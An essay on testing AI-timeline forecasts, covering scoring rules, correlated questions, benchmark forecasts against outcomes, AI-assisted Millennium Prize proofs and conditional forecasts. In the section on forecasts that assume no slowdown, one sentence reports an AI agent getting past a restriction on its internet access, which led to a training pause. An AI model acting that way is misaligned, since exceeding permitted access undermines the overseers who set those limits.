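Forecasters can now ask AI these questions too. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that humans were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake its best forecasters by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

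Most of these systems are ordinary language models with software that guides them through a long research process. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a reviewer asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it put the probability at 7 percent. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a rival company, Preseen, describes speed as the main advantage. An AI can do a week's research in half an hour and look up a base rate for almost every step. The article also warns that tournaments like the Cup are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

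The questions AI has mastered are mostly short-term and factual. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that many are about standard data series, such as interest rates and share prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in finding limits to AI forecasting, but this limit is real. ForecastBench also includes questions up to ten years ahead, but their answers won't be known until the 2030s.

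Decisions about AI policy usually need a conditional forecast, such as how a limit on training runs would change the date of AGI. According to an article in Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best humans. They are now testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which, unlike in the world economy, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

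These systems may be bad at forecasting AI progress, because the best human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated it. The institute's researchers said that telling an AI to assume a fast timeline doesn't help much, because the AI then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies.

A chatbot's unaided opinion is even weaker evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to a question from the AI Impacts survey. The models' training data probably included a good deal about what researchers think, so their answers can't count as independent evidence.

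Researchers could test how well an AI forecasts decades ahead by training it only on text from before some past date and asking it about the decades that followed. They could check its forecasts immediately. But the AI would have much less text to learn from than current models, so a poor result might only show that it was a weaker model.

The forecast about the common cold in 2040 is also difficult because it depends on when transformative AI arrives. The AI explained that halving colds would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so its 7 percent may cover only futures without transformative AI. Suppose transformative AI has a 35 percent chance of arriving early enough to help, and would raise the chance of success to 40 percent. If the 7 percent does exclude those futures, the overall chance is 0.65 × 7 + 0.35 × 40, or about 19 percent.

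## Why these forecasts are hard to test

The question about colds will have an answer in 2040, which anyone can compare with the AI's forecast of 7 percent. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive may never have a date when it can be checked this way. Until transformative AI arrives, people can judge the forecasters only by indirect evidence, mostly the years that have passed without it and the shorter-term questions that already have answers.

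### What a quiet year shows

Suppose Nina gives transformative AI a 2 percent chance of arriving in any given year and Omar gives it 10 percent. Omar thinks it will probably come within seven years, while Nina's median is about 34 years away. If five years pass without it, the probabilities they had given to that outcome are

Nina: 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

Omar: 0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59

The five quiet years therefore favour Nina's view over Omar's by 0.90 to 0.59, or about 1.5 to 1. Someone who had found the two views equally credible should now put about 60 percent on Nina's and 40 percent on Omar's. It would take about 35 quiet years to favour Nina's view by 20 to 1.

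An arrival would be more informative. If transformative AI arrived in the first year, the evidence would favour Omar's forecast by 5 to 1, but it would be too late to use that forecast to prepare.

Confident short-range forecasts are easier to test. If someone in December 2026 gives a 90 percent chance of transformative AI arriving by the end of 2027 and it doesn't, the evidence favours Nina's forecast over theirs by about 10 to 1. But if two people agree about every year up to 2040 and disagree about the rest of the century, waiting won't show which of them is right until after 2040.

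### Scoring a probability

When a question does have an answer, forecasters usually score predictions with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70 percent gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50 percent every time always gets 0.25.

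The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is zero only when p equals q. For example, someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely and says so expects a score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 100 percent would raise the expected score to 0.30.

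The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities, which matters for events that most people consider unlikely. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. On a yes-or-no question, these forecasts would get Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, which look almost equally bad even though the experts gave the outcome nearly four times the probability.

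The *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, reflects that ratio. It is also a proper scoring rule, and comparing Nina's and Omar's total scores over the five years gives the same 1.5 to 1. But if an event happens to which a forecaster gave zero probability, the forecaster's total score is infinitely bad, whatever else they got right.

### Thirty questions can be worth two

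One event can't test anybody's calibration, but forecasters can also be scored on dozens of questions about AI that resolve sooner. This works well only if the questions provide separate evidence, but many share causes. If developers find a better way to train models, for example, scores in coding, mathematics and computer use may all beat expectations at once.

Suppose a forecaster answers n questions, the errors all have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

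(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With k independent questions it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would be just as informative:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Thirty questions with a correlation ρ of 0.5 are equivalent to k = 30/15.5, or about 1.9, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind would hardly help, because k cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. If the correlation were only 0.1, the 30 questions would be equivalent to almost eight independent ones.

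The true correlation is unknown, but Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests it can be high. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts about halfway between the new trend and the old one. The faster trend continued, so several of his forecasts were too low for the same reason. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

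A tournament can reduce the problem by mixing benchmark questions with questions on other topics, such as hospital use, robot sales or wages. The answers would share fewer causes, but most would reveal less about how capable AI is.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

Even a long forecasting record on independent questions might not show which forecasters are right about transformative AI, because short-range questions usually have a recent trend to follow and a clear rule for deciding the answer.

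The 2022 tournament was partly meant to test whether short-range accuracy correlates with particular long-range views. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute assessed the results, 38 of these questions had known outcomes. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on those 38 with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

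This could mean that short-range skill is no guide to long-range questions, or that 38 questions were too few to measure anyone's skill properly. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups of participants, so luck may account for much of the difference between individuals. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would shrink to 0.2 in the data. The tournament therefore gives no reason to prefer the long-range views of its most accurate forecasters, but it can't show that their skill is irrelevant.

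In the same results, superforecasters and experts did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple formulas. Transformative AI would break such trends, so success on these questions is little evidence of who would predict it.

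### The record on AI

Older predictions of when AI would arrive are a poor test of how well people can forecast it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 of them and found expert forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". The comparison with non-experts should carry little weight, because AI Impacts later traced it to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. Most of the older predictions were also informal and vague about what they predicted, and nobody tracked them. A prediction of human-level AI by 2000 has failed, but one for 2060 cannot have failed yet, so the failures so far come mainly from people who expected it soonest.

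Recent forecasts give probabilities for precise questions. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI. They had forecast results at the Mathematical Olympiad and scores on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7 percent chance and domain experts 24.6 percent. However, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The participants therefore weren't sceptical about all technology, and a rule such as "experts always underestimate progress" would have failed on the climate questions.

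Forecasts in a later survey were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares its respondents' median forecasts with the best scores reached by the end of 2025. The medians were basically right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. They were fairly close for coding and simple computer use, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

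The LEAP expert panel made forecasts with later deadlines, and results on several questions have already exceeded its forecasts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, would be 14 percent. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gives the outcomes for this question and several others. The table combines these figures with two from Epoch AI's survey.

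| Quantity | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

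Todd's own forecasts were more aggressive than most but still often too low. He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Three of his formal forecasts had outcomes within the ranges he gave, and the two that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

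In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would happen after 22 to 29 months. This is a good result for such a detailed and aggressive forecast, and Todd counts it among the most accurate. He also notes that the scenario described the course of events they considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Events could therefore lag behind the scenario and still be ahead of that median.

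A single figure for the pace hides large differences between predictions. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion at that time, so revenue was well ahead of the scenario even though events as a whole were behind it. The people who wrote the scenario are also grading it themselves, and they have so far graded only the opening. Someone who expected fast progress on benchmarks but no takeoff could also have predicted much of that opening, because the disputed part, in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, comes later.

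### What Todd's comparison leaves out

Todd's choice of questions favours his overall finding that nearly everyone except company leaders expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He picked the questions in October 2026, when he already knew many of the answers, and several come from the one panel he had joined. Most are about software, where progress is easy to measure and has been fast. Few are about robots, self-driving cars or AI's reliability in ordinary offices.

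Grading forecasts early adds another bias. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low during the year, but can't be proved too high until the year ends. The bias is stronger for questions about when something will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent milestones a 10 percent chance each of arriving in any year, and these probabilities are correct. After 18 months, one or two of the ten will probably have arrived, years before the forecaster's median date. Someone who graded only those would conclude that the forecaster's dates were far too late.

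Epoch AI's survey largely avoids this selection bias because its questions all came due at the same time, and its median forecasts look much better than those in Todd's comparison. The shorter horizon probably helped too. People were forecasting less than a year ahead, so a misjudged growth rate had less time to produce a large error. But selection can't explain all the forecasting errors. The panel that expected 14 percent by the end of 2026 clearly misjudged that benchmark, since the result had already reached 53 percent a year earlier.

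Benchmark results can't confirm forecasts of social change. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now, but this is only weak evidence for slow timelines. Someone who expects explosive growth in the 2030s and someone who expects none before 2060 would both have predicted ordinary growth in 2026. If the first had given it a probability of 95 percent and the second 99 percent, seeing it would favour the slower view by only 1.04 to 1.

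A forecaster could also predict every benchmark score correctly and still be badly wrong about what those scores mean for jobs. To test the link between scores and jobs, forecasters would need to state in advance what economic effect they expect from AI systems that reach a given score, and when they expect it.

### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize problem?

Questions about mathematics should be easy to settle, since a proof is either valid or not. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) used a looser criterion, and its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would "solve or substantially assist"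 in solving a Millennium problem.

AI companies or their employees claimed results on three of the problems in the autumn of 2026, and each claim raises a different difficulty.

The first came on 8 September, when OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof by an internal AI system that the equations for fluid motion can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and that OpenAI claims to have solved the two that amount to a disproof. OpenAI also supplied the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code doesn't match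 the written proof. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

In October OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces. A full solution has to show that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists OpenAI had chosen accepted its proof of the first part on 10 November, but the second part remains open.

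The strongest claim is for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day two organisations that support Lean and its mathematics library certified both the proof and the statement it proves, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean shows only that the code proves the statement as written, so people still have to confirm that the statement matches the real problem.

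It is less clear whether AI solved the Riemann hypothesis than whether it has been solved at all. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he was not yet expert in. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was very excited by the result but noted that no human fully understands it yet. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

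In early December 2026, the answer to the forecasting question therefore depended on its exact wording:

| What has to be true | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI solved a Millennium problem or substantially helped to solve one | Yes, by 21 November |
| AI solved one with no human choosing the approach | Unclear: Alpöge steered the Riemann proof, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and code don't match |
| People understand the solution | No, at least for the Riemann proof |
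| The Clay Institute has awarded its prize for AI's solution | No |

These differences can determine whether a forecaster scores well or badly. Todd had given a 7 percent chance by December 2027. If substantial help is enough, the event has happened and Todd's Brier score is 0.86, which is very poor. If the rule required a prize, the answer in December 2027 would still be no, because the institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a qualifying publication, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Todd's score would then be 0.005, which is almost perfect.

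Although the question covered a specific list of problems and an institution judges the solutions, forecasters still couldn't have determined the answer without dispute. The rules were written for proofs that a human writes and other humans understand before accepting. Forecasters can reduce such disputes by naming a judge and saying in advance how to treat partial solutions and human help, but they can't foresee every way AI will change the activity in question. Questions about "AGI" and "all white-collar work" will be much harder to settle.

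The survey's median of 2054 for mathematics now looks decades too late on any reasonable reading. Moving the same researchers' dates for HLMI earlier by the same amount would be a mistake, because mathematics is unusually easy to train AI for. Software such as Lean can check a proof automatically, and most jobs have no equivalent.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An AI forecast may influence the people whose decisions it is about. Sarma and colleagues describe how optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment and slow it down. Similarly, Moore's law came true partly because chip makers used it as a roadmap.

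A warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that an AI company's agents will cause a serious accident this year, and the company responds with precautions that cut the risk to 5 percent. If the year passes without an accident, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.36. Someone who had said 5 percent from the start gets 0.0025 and looks like a much better forecaster, even though the risk was that low only because of the warning.

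A forecast's effect on events is very hard to measure because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Forecasters can limit the damage to their records by stating how they expect people to respond. The forecaster in the example could have given 60 percent without new precautions and 5 percent with them, and only the second figure would then count.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

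In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their November forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, a weaker assumption.

By September 2026 it was already unclear whether these conditions still held. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it paused training again after an agent got past a restriction on its internet access. Read strictly, the condition "as fast as is technically feasible" was no longer met, so the August forecast would have lapsed. A two-week pause is probably too short to count as a "substantial" slowdown, but a series of pauses might add up to one. If the predicted AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, the forecasters could blame the pauses, critics could call that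 an excuse, and the wording wouldn't settle which of them was right.

A numerical rule would help. For example, forecasters could agree that any pause in training by the leading company extends the deadline by the length of the pause, and that pauses totalling more than six months void the forecast. But the rule would treat two weeks without training as two weeks without progress, which may be wrong if researchers spend the time preparing the next experiment.

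Conditional forecasts have a less obvious problem too. Companies and governments are more likely to slow down when AI is advancing quickly, so the futures in which nobody slows down are not a fair sample. Suppose that fast and slow technical progress are equally likely, and that without a slowdown the AI in question would arrive by 2028 with a probability of 90 percent if progress is fast and 20 percent if it is slow. Suppose also that people slow down in 60 percent of the fast futures and 10 percent of the slow ones. The chance of arrival, given that nobody slows down, is

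(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 42%

If someone could instead prevent a slowdown in all of these futures, the chance would be 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20, or 55 percent. A government choosing a policy needs this figure rather than the 42 percent, which is the chance after learning that no slowdown happened. Forecasters who write "assuming no slowdown" rarely specify which of the two they mean.

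### Partial tests

*Backtests* can be run immediately. A forecaster can take METR's time horizons from spring 2025, when o3's horizon was 110 minutes, and predict the best model's horizon ten months later. The long-run doubling time of 207 days gives about five hours, and the 143-day doubling time measured for 2024 gives nearly eight. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours. The faster trend came closer, but the estimate's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours barely ruled out the slower trend. METR had also changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

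Backtests of this kind can expose a method that would have failed badly in the past, but the series is too short for them to show much more. The data from 2019 to 2026 contain only three separate two-year periods and no complete ten-year one. METR also devised the time horizon measure in 2025, when it could already see how AI had developed. A forecaster in 2019 would have had to choose a measure without knowing which one would produce a straight line.

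Backtesting an AI forecaster, or testing it on questions whose answers are already known, is harder still because the model may have learned the answers during training or may find them in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that such tests are prone to errors and leaks of this kind.

*Milestones fixed in advance* avoid hindsight. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. To turn this into a test, forecasters would have to specify the projects, name a judge, and then publish their probabilities before a set date. The best milestones are those to which forecasters with rival views give very different probabilities. If people with short timelines give a milestone 90 percent and people with long ones give it 30 percent, its arrival favours short timelines by 3 to 1, and its absence favours long ones by 7 to 1. If they gave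 it 95 and 90 percent, its arrival would do almost nothing to distinguish the two views, however impressive it looked.

Some forecast milestones are still unresolved. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. Naming Bostrom makes it clear who decides, but forecasters then have to predict his opinion as well as AI's abilities.

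*Conditional questions* with near deadlines can test whether forecasters understand causes. For example, forecasters could predict what a benchmark score will be if the next large model uses ten times as much training compute as the last, and what it will be if the model uses only twice as much. Only one of the two conditions can come true, so the organisers have to cancel the other question, and they need to ask many more questions to learn as much. Sarma and colleagues favour conditional questions because a decision maker who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether any available action would change that.

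Models that make intermediate predictions can be shown wrong before the final event. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that METR's estimate implied for Anthropic by November 2026. If that estimate is right, the odds would have shifted by a factor of at least 5 towards a rival model that had given the speed-up a 20 percent chance. The forecasters have since adjusted their model to fit the speed-up, so it isn't evidence for the new version, which only its predictions for 2027 and later can test.

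Their simple model of coding uplift can produce such predictions. With Kokotajlo's August figures, it predicts that AI will make programmers at the leading companies three times as fast by January 2027, five times by June and nine times by November. Outsiders could check these predictions long before the date the model gives for an Automated Coder. But estimates of the uplift in 2026 already ranged from METR's 1.04 to the Anthropic staff's 4, so the check will show little unless the forecasters also say in advance whose measurement they will accept.
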